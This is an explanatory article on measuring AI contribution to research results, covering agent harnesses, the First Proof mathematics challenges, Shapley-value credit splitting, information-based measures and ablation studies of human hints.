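# How much of a research result is the AI's: measuring human steering and AI contribution

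## What it means to say an AI produced a research result

Measuring AI contribution means finding out how much of a research result, such as a proof, an algorithm or an experiment, came from an artificial intelligence (AI) system and how much from the people who used it. This became pressing in 2026, when AI systems began to settle open research problems in large numbers. That October, the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased system. The system had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* by the Stanford mathematician Liu (2026). The manuscripts credit "OpenAI" rather than any individual, but someone at the company still had to decide what to attempt, what to release and how much to check before release.

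### Models, agents and proof checkers

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The prompt is the text the model starts from. It is typically a question, along with any definitions, references, hints and instructions a person has added.

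An agent is a language model together with software, called a harness, that lets it act. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to search the literature or run a program, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A harness can also keep notes between sessions or pass a draft to a second copy of the model for criticism.

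People design the harness, and its design can determine whether the model solves a problem. Liu, who helped build a harness called Rethlas, gives several comparisons. On a problem about algebraic groups, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro produced a wrong proof, while Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, produced a correct one in 44 minutes, given only the problem statement. On the Manin constant conjecture in number theory, GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance on its own but none inside Rethlas, where a separate agent checked its proofs. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't give a success rate, but they complicate the idea of an AI working without guidance. Rethlas gives its model written instructions that encode mathematicians' habits, such as working out toy examples and looking for counterexamples, so the software already contains some of the advice a person might otherwise have typed into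 the conversation.

A proof checker is software that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from what came before. The best known is Lean. People or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in Lean's formal language, and a small trusted program checks them. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced theorem, which can be hard when the theorem is complicated.

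### One project from start to finish

Suppose a mathematician, Mara, studies computer networks. She starts with thirty open questions from the literature and strikes out eighteen that look dull or hopeless. One of the remaining twelve is how many cables a certain kind of network can lose before some message must take a long detour. For each question she writes a one-page prompt with the definitions and the known partial answers. She has done some steering, which is human input that directs the AI's work through the choice of problem, hints, feedback, or changes of approach.

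In real projects, people nearly always choose the question. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) classified 24 AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, and people had formulated or selected the question in every one. OpenAI's team likewise gave its model the unit-distance conjecture, which the model disproved in May 2026, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. The conjecture was an 80-year-old guess by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie the same distance apart. Picking a famous conjecture off a list takes little insight, but working out what the question should be can be most of the research, as *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) points out. It gives the example of the Poincaré conjecture, which Perelman could prove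 only because Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics for them.

Mara's agent runs overnight on all twelve questions. In eight runs it admits failure, and in three it produces hopeless proofs. Its proof for the cable question is also wrong, but Mara thinks the approach has promise. She replies that the argument breaks down when the network has a bottleneck, and that counting cuts might work better than counting paths. She starts five new runs with that advice, and two of them produce correct proofs.

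Mara's advice was two sentences long and the proof runs to nine pages, but length is a poor guide to who had the idea. Tian and Narayanan argue that a short lemma from an AI deserves prominent mention if it removes the main obstacle. A short human hint deserves the same treatment, and sometimes so does a human's rejection of a wrong approach. *A Human-AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (2026) describes a physics collaboration in which the AI explored routes quickly while the human ruled out the wrong ones until they found one that worked. Accounts of such work can make this kind of input sound minor. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research questions that Abouzaid and colleagues had assembled, keeping the answers private. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision",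 which included suggesting that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.

Mara's agent takes six hours to carry out the idea, and she is asleep for most of them. AI systems most often run unattended during execution, though people tend to get involved again in longer projects. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, describes a top level of autonomy at which the researcher is still expected to inspect progress reports and adjust priorities. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an AI model, the developers rated the autonomy of AI in their own workflow on a scale that ends at level 5. Running experiments reached level 4 and designing the model's architecture was at level 2, a difference between execution and design that a single label for the whole project would have hidden.

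Mara now has two correct proofs and keeps the shorter. She also doesn't mention the eleven questions that produced no result. Both are forms of selection, which means choosing which of several AI outputs or attempted problems to pursue or publish. OpenAI selected among outputs for some First Proof problems, presenting the attempt its staff judged best out of a few. Selection adds nothing to the proof itself, but it changes what a reader can infer from it. Someone who sees only Mara's paper can't know that she succeeded on one question out of twelve. The mathematician Terence Tao complains in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that, in much of the public evidence, people announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the human scaffolding and the computing power.

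To choose well, Mara had to tell good proofs from bad ones. This is verification, which means establishing that an output is correct, by human reading, experiment or a proof checker. She read the short proof line by line, then had the agent translate it into Lean and compared the formal statement with her own. Checking the proof this way did not make it hers. Tian and Narayanan insist on keeping the origin of an argument separate from its checking. In one of their cases, Dimitris Papailiopoulos directed a group of agents that bounded the capacity of a noisy communication channel to within one hundredth of a bit. The agents developed the arguments, reviewed one another's proofs and drafted the manuscript. Exact computations support the numerical parts, but Papailiopoulos wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan infer that neither a human expert nor a proof checker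 had completely checked the reasoning that connects those numbers to the channel, and they treat the result as provisional.

Finally, the agent drafts the paper. Mara rewrites the introduction and adds a missing reference to a colleague's lemma that the proof depends on. Her university then announces that an AI system has autonomously solved an open problem in network theory.

Whether that is false depends on how much of the project "autonomously" covers. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, a Google DeepMind team (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its AI agent Aletheia completed a calculation in arithmetic geometry "without any human intervention", and that all of the mathematical content came from the AI. The team also reports that the problem arose in earlier work by human mathematicians, and that people gave Aletheia the task and wrote the final paper. Their phrase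 therefore covers the work between the question and the solution. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) applies a much wider standard, under which "end-to-end" autonomy includes selecting the problem and communicating the result. The Aletheia calculation does not meet that standard, because people supplied the problem and wrote the paper. Mara's project does not meet even the narrower one, because of her hint.

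A stated protocol shows which stages of the work were left to the AI more clearly than an adjective does. For example, for the third set of First Proof questions, in October 2026, the organisers gave each system 24 hours for ten problems and allowed no interactive human help. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that the contributors supplied problems they had already solved, and that thirty experts reviewed the anonymised answers.

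### Four questions inside one claim

Even when every stage of a project is recorded, "the AI did it" can answer four different questions. In Mara's project, each question has a different answer.

To find out whether the AI could have produced the result alone, someone would give the same agent the cable question many times without Mara's advice. If twenty such runs all failed, this agent, given this prompt, very probably could not have done it alone. That may soon change as the model improves. OpenAI's model was still in training during the First Proof attempt, and OpenAI reports that it solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training went on. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from training, because staff were also suggesting strategies and choosing among attempts during that period. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not a properly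 controlled evaluation.

A separate question is whether the result would have happened without the AI. Mara would have given up on the cable question after a week. But suppose a group in Seoul had the same theorem in draft and posted it a month later. Then the AI gave Mara a theorem she would not otherwise have had, but brought it to mathematics only a month sooner. The counterfactual contribution, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without one party's input, therefore depends on whose outcome one looks at. An AI can also contribute a different proof of a result that would have stood without it. Before the Aletheia calculation, one of Google DeepMind's models had solved a related problem whose answer the mathematicians already knew. Feng and colleagues say that the mathematicians preferred the AI's solution to their own and replaced the proofs in their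 paper.

The effect of AI on speed or cost is measured as a ratio, which depends on what is counted. Mara spent 20 hours on the cable question over ten days. She guesses that a proof by hand would have taken her 400 hours over eighty days. That makes the AI's uplift, the factor by which access to it raises a person's speed or output, 20 in working hours and 8 in calendar time. If she also counts the 10 hours she spent reading the agent's output on the other eleven questions, the uplift in working hours drops to about 13. The 400 hours is also a guess about work she never did, and without the AI she would have quit after a week.

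Published cost figures usually cover only one side of such a ratio. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, puts the cost of the tokens needed to find ten solutions at roughly $2,000. For the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average per result equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's top consumer service. These figures make the computation look very cheap, but they leave out the hours people spent preparing manuscripts, and nobody knows what the same theorems would have required without AI. Uplift therefore can't be calculated from them.

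Credit for a result and responsibility for its errors can fall to different parties. In Mara's case, she had the idea of counting cuts, the agent produced the construction, and her colleague supplied an intermediate lemma. If the Lean statement turns out to lack a condition, Mara is responsible, although she wrote none of the proof. OpenAI made the same distinction in August. It said that its system had generated the arguments, that the staff who helped prepare the manuscripts took responsibility for their correctness, and that claiming human authorship of a fully AI-generated proof would be a misrepresentation. Feng and colleagues make a similar distinction but conclude that only people should be authors, however much the AI contributed, because authorship means accountability and only people can bear it.

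One of these answers can change without changing the others. If eighteen of the twenty runs without the hint had succeeded, the AI could have done the work alone, but the group in Seoul would still have posted the theorem a month later, and Mara would still be responsible for the errors. In the story as it stands, the agent fails without Mara's hint and Mara fails without the agent. Crediting each with everything that depended on them would therefore add up to more than 100 per cent, and any formula for dividing credit has to deal with that overlap. Tian and Narayanan decline to give percentage splits partly for this reason, and partly because time spent, amount of text and number of proof steps would each give a different figure.

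Different institutions need different answers. Journals need to know who takes responsibility for a paper and where its arguments came from, and several publishers ask authors to disclose AI use, sometimes with the prompts. In Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?*, the computer scientist Christoph Riedl objects that a prompt is only a small part of what may be a conversation of several days. Patent offices generally accept only people as inventors, so they need to know whether a person conceived the invention, and Mara's two sentences about cuts could matter more to them than the nine pages that followed. AI companies need to know how much AI speeds up research, because some of their safety policies take effect once AI accelerates AI research by a stated amount. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes, among other measures,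 giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and mixed teams. If AI alone does better than the mixed teams, a company could hand over more of the work. If the mixed teams do better, people still add something, though what they add depends on whether they were reviewing the AI's output or working on separate parts of the task.

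## Ways to divide credit for a joint result

Mara's cable theorem needed both her hint and the agent's work. Dividing the credit is like splitting a profit that none of the business partners could have earned alone. Economists usually start by writing down what every possible team would achieve. For one person and one AI system, that means four quantities: the expected result with neither, with the human alone, with the AI alone, and with both.

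Suppose Mara takes up a new question, about how fast a message can spread through a network, and allows a month for it. Her chance of settling it by herself is 0.2. The agent's chance, given the question and no further help, is 0.3. Together they have a chance of 0.8, and if neither works on it the chance is 0. (If the group in Seoul were also working on the question, the chance with neither would be above 0, and Mara and the agent could share credit only for the rise above that baseline.)

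Nobody can observe all four quantities for a single theorem, because the month happens only once. Randomised trials can estimate their averages over many tasks. The rest of this example treats them as known to show how much disagreement remains even then.

### Three answers from the same numbers

The AI's share of the credit depends on which comparison is used. If each party is credited with what it achieves alone, the AI gets 0.3 of the joint 0.8, or 37.5 per cent, and Mara gets 25 per cent. The remaining 37.5 per cent is credited to neither.

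Another rule measures how much the pair's chance of success would fall if one of them dropped out, as a share of their joint chance. Without the agent, the chance falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so the AI's share is 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent. Without Mara it falls by 0.5, so her share is 62.5 per cent. The shares add up to 137.5 per cent. If the pair would succeed whenever Mara or the agent would have succeeded alone, then the AI was necessary in 75 per cent of the pair's successes and Mara in 62.5 per cent. Both were therefore necessary in at least 37.5 per cent of the successes, and the total exceeds 100 per cent because the rule counts those successes twice.

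The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, always gives shares that add up to the whole. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) explains it by imagining that the parties join the project one at a time in random order. Each party's value is the amount it adds on joining, averaged over all the possible orders. Mara and the agent can join in two orders. If Mara joins first, she adds 0.2 and the agent then adds 0.6. If the agent joins first, it adds 0.3 and Mara then adds 0.5. The agent's average is 0.45 and Mara's is 0.35, which are about 56 and 44 per cent of the joint 0.8.

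| Rule | AI's share | Mara's share | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result each achieves alone | 37.5% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Loss if each drops out | 75% | 62.5% | 137.5% |
| Shapley value | 56.25% | 43.75% | 100% |

### Where the Shapley value comes from

The same procedure works for any number of parties. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the Shapley value to measure how useful each language model is to a team of models, gives a short derivation. What party i adds depends only on which parties are already there, and not on the order in which they came. One can therefore group the orders by the set S of parties that precede i. If there are n parties and v(S) is the expected result of the team S, party i's value is the sum, over every set S that leaves i out, of

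|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of parties in S. The fraction is the proportion of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two parties it is always one half.

The usual defence of averaging over random orders is that no other rule satisfies four axioms. The defence matters because the averaging may look arbitrary when nobody on a real project joins at random. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) calls the axioms efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. Efficiency means that the shares add up to what the full team creates. Symmetry means that interchangeable parties get equal shares. The null player axiom gives nothing to a party that never changes the result. Additivity means that a party's share of two combined projects is the sum of its shares in each. Sobolev's *Shapley value* uses only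 three axioms, because its efficiency axiom also ensures that null players get nothing.

For Mara and the agent, we can prove that these axioms allow only one answer by splitting the project into three imaginary ones. The first is worth 0.2 to any team that includes Mara, the second is worth 0.3 to any team that includes the agent, and the third is worth 0.3 only to a team with both. Their values add up to the original ones: 0.2 for Mara alone, 0.3 for the agent alone and 0.8 for the pair. The agent makes no difference to the first project, so by the null player axiom and efficiency Mara gets the whole 0.2. By the same reasoning, the agent gets the whole 0.3 from the second. In the third, the two are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them 0.15 each. By additivity, each one's credit is the sum of their shares, which is 0.35 for Mara and 0.45 for the agent.

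Neyman showed that the axioms need to hold only for games built from the original game and its subgames (the same game with some parties left out). The three imaginary projects are games of this kind, which limits the objection that additivity relies on projects nobody is undertaking.

### Why the numbers do not settle the split

The three rules agree when contributions add up. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle accelerated by gravity and electricity. Physics has a separate law for each force, so it makes sense to ask which accounts for more of the acceleration. If Mara's and the agent's contributions added up in the same way, their joint chance would be 0.5, and every rule in the table would give the AI 0.3 of that 0.5, or 60 per cent.

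Alone, the AI has a 0.3 chance of success and the human 0.2, but together they have a 0.8 chance. These chances don't determine how to divide the extra 0.3 they gain by working together. If each party must get at least what it could achieve alone, the AI's share can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, or 37.5 to 75 per cent of the total. The Shapley value takes the midpoint, 56.25 per cent. Splitting the extra in proportion to what each can do alone would give the AI 60 per cent, which isn't obviously less fair.

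The midpoint comes from the symmetry axiom, which treats Mara and the agent as interchangeable because neither can produce the extra 0.3 without the other. The split doesn't depend on how original, difficult or costly their work was. Dividing the extra equally is therefore a value judgement, as is giving a person's idea more credit than a machine's search.

The AI's share of the credit also depends on how one counts the parties. Suppose a proof needs all three of Mara's hint, a language model and the harness that runs the model. If they count as three parties, each gets a third of the credit, so the AI side gets two thirds. If the model and harness count as one AI system, the AI side's share drops to a half.

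A player's Shapley value also depends on whether others can fill the same role. In one of Shapley's examples, players hold left or right gloves, and only a complete pair is worth a dollar. With one glove of each kind, each holder's value is 50 cents. If a third player joins with another right glove, the holder of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. Similarly, if Mara's hint is indispensable and either of two equally good agents could use it, she gets two thirds of the credit. This split is a sensible measure of bargaining power, but it seems less sensible as a measure of who did the intellectual work, since the agent that wrote the proof gets the same sixth as the agent that did nothing.

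Baron, Beebee and colleagues argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors Contribute?* that people who ask for degrees of causation don't need them, because they can appeal directly to other features of the world that come in degrees. For AI-assisted research, that would mean reporting the chance of success without the AI, or without the human, with no overall percentage. This works well for a company deciding whether to buy an AI system, but someone who has to divide prize money still needs a rule, and would do better to choose it before knowing who benefits.

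### When either alone would have been enough

Now suppose the question is easier, and Mara and the agent would each be certain to settle it alone. The four quantities become 0, 1, 1 and 1. Each deserves 100 per cent of the credit if we judge by what they can do alone, but none if we judge by what the pair would lose without them. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where two causes are present and either would have been enough. The Shapley value gives half to each, because whoever joins first adds everything and the other adds nothing.

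This will come up more often as AI models improve. If Mara's chance alone is the original 0.2, and a new model raises the agent's chance alone from 0.3 to 0.8 while the pair's chance stays at 0.8, Mara's Shapley share falls from 44 per cent to 12.5 per cent, even if she does the same work.

It would be odd to conclude that nobody contributed to an overdetermined theorem. Describing the outcome more precisely removes part of the confusion. Say Mara finished her proof on the 10th, and the agent, working separately, would have finished on the 12th. The proof is hers, and her counterfactual contribution is getting the theorem proved two days sooner. Historians and prize committees mostly care about who produced the proof, while a manager deciding where Mara should spend next month may care more about the two days. Splitting the credit equally serves neither purpose well, because the agent produced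 nothing that anyone used.

One alternative is to leave the overlap undivided. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend a method that splits the information two sources carry about an outcome into four parts. Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a fair coin toss. With H for the human, A for the AI and Y for the outcome, the formula is

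I(H, A; Y) = unique(H) + unique(A) + redundant + synergistic

Unique information is available from only one contributor. Redundant information is available from either, as when both already know the answer. Synergistic information is available only from the two together. Unlike a single percentage, the method therefore distinguishes information that either could have supplied from information that required both.

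Partial information decomposition still requires choosing a definition of redundancy, the information that the human and the AI both carry. One can measure how much information the human carries, how much the AI carries and how much they carry jointly, but this gives only three equations for four unknown parts. A definition of redundancy makes it possible to solve for all four. Riedl and Rosas mostly use the smaller of the two individual amounts, and they acknowledge that researchers have proposed several rival definitions with partly incompatible aims.

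### Measuring contribution by information in the text

All of these rules need to know what would have happened with a different team. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a measure that needs only the human's input, the finished text and a language model that can assign probabilities to text. If x is the input and y is the output, the human contribution is

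[log p(y given x) − log p(y)] / [−log p(y)]

The human contribution is the fraction of the output's self-information that the human's input removes. Self-information measures how improbable the text is under a model that has not been given that input. If a text carries 1,000 bits without the input and 300 bits with it, the input removes 700 bits and the human contribution is 70 per cent. The score will be high when the AI merely polishes a detailed draft and low when the human only asks for "a poem about autumn".

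Xie and colleagues tested the measure on AI-assisted texts from several creative domains and found that the score distinguished between different degrees of human input. This is good evidence that the score tracks how much of a text's content a person supplied, but it does not show whether the score tracks the importance of an idea.

This matters for research because the formula limits the credit a short hint can receive, however decisive the hint was. The information that a hint carries about a proof equals the information that the proof carries about the hint, so it can't exceed the information in the hint. If Mara's two sentences about counting cuts contain 150 bits and the nine-page proof contains 3,000, her contribution can't exceed 5 per cent, even if the agent would never have found the proof without her. Padding the proof with routine calculation would lower her score further.

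The measure can credit a hint even if none of the hint's words appear in the proof. If the hint makes a whole line of argument more likely, every step of that argument becomes less surprising, and the hint gets credit for all of them. However, this only raises the score towards the ceiling.

A better reply is to redefine y as the event that the project succeeds. With the earlier chances of 0.3 for the agent alone and 0.8 for the pair, the formula now gives Mara 81 per cent. Her few words do little to predict the wording of nine pages, but her involvement makes a correct proof much more likely. Starting from Mara's own chance of 0.2 and adding the AI's input gives the AI 86 per cent. The shares again add up to far more than 100 per cent, and using the formula this way requires estimating chances of success, which Xie and colleagues' version avoids.

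Another way to divide credit is by who shaped the goals of the work. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, break the goals of a collaboration into specific requirements and trace each one back through the conversation. In 638 real logs, AI models did only 11 to 26 per cent of the goal-shaping, though they contributed much more to the detailed requirements. A method like this could identify Mara's hint as a change of direction, regardless of its length. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that even an accurate trace can't determine whether the AI's part should reduce someone's professional credit or who is responsible for harm.

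### Ability alone and ability with AI

The example so far treats "Mara with the agent" as one fixed quantity, but people differ in how well they use AI. Riedl and Weidmann (*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, 2025) tried to separate this skill from ordinary problem-solving ability, using data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without an AI model. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Because this method estimates difficulty separately, a person who got hard questions doesn't look less able.

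Riedl and Weidmann modeled each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The two were statistically distinct, with a difference in predictive score of 50.9, about five times its standard error. Access to GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and access to the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 23. People with high ability still did best overall, but those with lower ability gained most. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with AI, but no better alone.

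Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but people could also do better than they would alone if the AI did all the work. To rule that out, Riedl and Rosas point to questions the AI could not solve by itself, on which people with access to the AI still improved (estimated effect 0.80, interval 0.59 to 1.01). People who gained more on the questions the AI could solve also tended to gain more on the ones it couldn't (correlation 0.80), which would be surprising if they were only copying answers. Riedl and Rosas conclude that the pairs had information that neither partner had alone.

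They also count it as synergy when the AI merely prompts a person to remember something, because under their definition the knowledge affects the answer only when the two interact. It is less clear that an AI deserves credit for a lemma Mara already knew. The evidence is weak for their further claim that AI gives no benefit to people with no skill at reading other minds. The estimate is −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, which is consistent with a large benefit or a large harm.

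A stricter test of synergy is whether the pair outperforms its better member. A meta-analysis found that, on average, it does not. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed that work and found tentative signs that pairs do better when people learn whether their answers were right, which lets them work out when to trust the AI. Mixed groups do pass the stricter test on some tasks. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* found that they beat both all-human and all-AI groups in a word-guessing experiment.

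*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides enough data to apply the whole framework. It reports how often online workers, AI models, and workers chatting with a model correctly answered 396 multiple-choice questions from a standard test. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a baseline of 0.25 for "neither". The table shows three of the results, for people who went straight to the AI, and the Shapley values calculated from them.

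| Questions and model | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Person's Shapley value | AI's Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-school maths, GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.445 |
| Physics, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Moral scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.385 | 0.085 |

In high-school maths, people did much better with GPT-4o than without it, but the pair did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. The person's contribution comes out at almost nothing, because people lower GPT-4o's score by about as much as they beat guessing on their own. (In the other two rows, the gap between the pair and its better member could be due to chance.) Much of the harm came from how people asked. They could not paste in the question, and they often left out something essential. More than 300 conversations ended in a wrong answer to a question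 GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o gave the person the correct answer in only 36 per cent of them.

Some people also reached the right answer in conversation with a model on questions it almost always got wrong by itself. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had supplied the answer. So a model that fails a question with the standard prompt may still be able to solve it with a different one.

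Even with a fixed question, the "AI alone" score depends on how the AI is prompted. GPT-4o scored 0.85 when it could write out its reasoning freely, but 0.49 on the same questions when Chang and colleagues showed it a few examples and made it answer with a single letter. Using 0.49 in the framework raises the person's share of the gain over guessing from about 1 per cent to 41 per cent, although the people and their conversations are the same.

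## Removing human input and running the AI again

The most direct way to find out whether a person's help mattered is to remove it and run the AI again, which researchers call ablation. Rerunning the AI without any help estimates how likely it is to succeed alone. Leaving out a different piece of help in each rerun can show which piece made success more likely.

### The procedure

Mara would start by listing everything people supplied to the cable project. Her advice to count cuts is the obvious item, but the list also includes the question, the definitions and partial answers in her prompt, her message that the first proof broke down at bottlenecks, and the instructions programmers wrote into the harness.

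She then keeps everything else the same: the version of the model, the tools the agent can use and the amount of computation in each run. Computation is easy to overlook, but it matters because human attention can substitute for it. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the First Proof questions. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia found a fast algorithm for one question without help. Two researchers got an equally fast one from a publicly available Gemini model, with much less computation, by sampling its answers and combining the best parts. If Mara removed her hint and also let the agent run ten times as long, she could not tell which change had caused any difference in the result.

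Before the first run, she also writes down what will count as success. For example, a run might count only if a colleague accepts the proof without knowing whether that run included the hint.

Now she removes the inputs one at a time and decides what to put in place of each. In her reply, she had told the agent that its proof was wrong and where, and suggested another approach. If she deletes the whole reply, the agent loses its second try as well as her idea. For a fairer comparison, she could keep the second try but say only that the proof is wrong. She could also test a version that mentions the bottleneck but leaves out the cuts. If the agent does as well with that version as with the full reply, her useful contribution was finding the error.

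Removing one input at a time can miss help that more than one input provides. Suppose one of the partial answers in Mara's prompt also counts cuts. The agent can then get the idea from either that partial answer or her hint, so it still succeeds when she removes only one of them, but it would fail if she removed both. Testing every combination would catch this, but five inputs have 32 combinations. A compromise that needs fewer runs is to remove each input alone and then all of them together.

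### How many runs are enough

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same agent with the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. In Mara's project, the agent failed once without the hint and then succeeded in two runs out of five with it. If its success rate were 40 per cent with or without the hint, it would fail a single run without it 60 per cent of the time. These runs are therefore very weak evidence that the hint helped.

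Suppose she runs the agent 20 times without the hint and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.14. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 20 failures therefore rule out success rates above about 14 per cent, but not lower ones. The same calculation gives the limit for other numbers of runs.

| Runs, all of them failures | Highest success rate that remains plausible |
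| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

An agent with a 14 per cent success rate succeeds about once in seven runs, so a company could run it a hundred times and use a proof checker to pick out the proofs that work. The claim that "the AI could not have done this alone" should therefore include the number of runs allowed, because an AI that fails in one run may succeed in at least one of a hundred.

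To show that the hint helped, Mara also has to repeat the runs that include it. If the agent succeeds in 8 of 20 runs with the hint and none of 20 without it, the result is convincing. If the hint had no effect, all eight successes would fall in the hinted runs by chance only about once in 600 times. With two successes in five hinted runs and none in five without the hint, the corresponding chance is 22 per cent.

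### First Proof

First Proof is the best-known test of what AI can do in research mathematics without human help. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to distinguish solving a problem from finding its solution in the literature, since the two are easily confused. They therefore used questions from their own research that they had already answered but never made public. Each proof was roughly five pages or less. They released ten of these questions on 5 February 2026 and the answers on 13 February.

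While choosing the questions, Abouzaid and colleagues had tried about twenty on leading models. They gave each system one attempt, with no replies or reruns. The best public systems struggled with many of the questions, but the researchers expected that they could get better answers by continuing the conversation.

Under the rules for the public challenge, which Feng and colleagues quote, an AI "should not rely on human input for any mathematical idea or content", and people could not help it isolate the core of the problem. The Google DeepMind team found cases these rules did not settle. Suppose a reviewer asks the AI to clarify a technical point, and the AI makes its argument more rigorous in response. The reviewer has supplied no mathematical idea, so the team thought this could still count as autonomous if everyone could read the transcript. But it takes an expert to know which point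 is weak enough to ask about. The rules also did not seem to forbid an expert from choosing the best of many attempts, which the team considered a potentially huge advantage that has little to do with the AI's ability.

Feng and colleagues avoided the first problem by not interacting with the agent. They copied the questions into Aletheia unchanged, then had a model check and format its answers using a second prompt written in advance. They ran two versions of Aletheia, built on different base models, and emailed the solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the official answers came out. Both versions produced candidate solutions to the same six questions and returned nothing usable on the other four.

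Most of the experts the team consulted judged that Aletheia had solved all six. That score counts the better of two answers to each question. One version had four correct answers and the other had five, including one over which the experts disagreed. The team had also named a preferred answer to each question, and acknowledged using its own expertise to do so. So Aletheia produced the solutions without human help after receiving each question, but its score of six depended partly on human choices.

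Five of seven experts accepted the disputed answer, which was about smoothing a certain kind of surface. None claimed to have found an error, and they broadly agreed on which steps were sketchy. They disagreed about whether a proof with those gaps was "publishable after minor revisions", the standard the team had taken from the organisers' comments.

OpenAI gave its model more help. Its staff suggested strategies, asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after the staff had heard from experts, and set up exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. OpenAI counted five of the model's answers as probably correct. It had expected a sixth, the answer to the second question, to hold up too, but withdrew that judgement after reading the official commentary.

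The organisers had not planned for this. Scientific American reported that some of the outside submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues, and quoted the mathematician Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's founders: "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" The introduction to Kolda's essay *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls such input strictly against the rules. Asking a model to retry a promising strategy looks like a breach, because somebody had to recognise that the strategy was promising. Asking it to write out a step more fully is closer to the case that Google DeepMind's team found ambiguous.

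Together, the two companies solved eight of the ten questions, three of which both solved. Comparing their results would not show how much OpenAI's staff helped, because the companies used different models, different software and unknown amounts of computation. OpenAI could learn more by keeping its model fixed and replacing its staff's messages with standard ones. It took a step in this direction by adding an appendix of prompts meant to simulate the manual interactions. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the company now believes that a simple prompting strategy is enough for challenges of this kind. If so, the staff's suggestions contained little mathematics that the model could not have supplied. But the people who wrote the prompts had already seen which suggestions worked, so a fair test needs new questions.

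In the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves. Nature noted that in the first round they had been unable to check independently whether entrants had helped their systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers put each of four systems on a fresh rented server, gave it ten new questions in a single file and collected whatever it had written after at most 24 hours. The systems could use only publicly available models. For ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the organisers used the same prompt from OpenAI for all ten questions, with instructions to work very hard and not to return without a complete proof.

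Thirty mathematicians graded the answers, which were labelled with animal names instead of system names. Two or three mathematicians read each answer. To settle disputes like the one over the surface, the organisers told them to imagine a competent mathematician repairing a gap in an answer. If they would trust the repair without checking it, the answer needed only minor revisions and passed. At least one system passed on seven of the ten questions. No system made substantial progress on one of the geometry questions.

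A third round followed in October 2026, with proofs of up to 12 pages. Wrong answers received negative marks, so a system scored higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong answer. Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted nothing on five questions and got three right. According to First Proof's press release, each of the ten questions was solved by at least one system.

| Round | Who ran the systems | Who judged the answers | Best result |
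| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | The entrants | Experts chosen by entrants, and informal public discussion | Aletheia, 6 of 10, better of two answers |
| June 2026 | The organisers | Two or three referees per answer | ProofCouncil, 7 of 10 |
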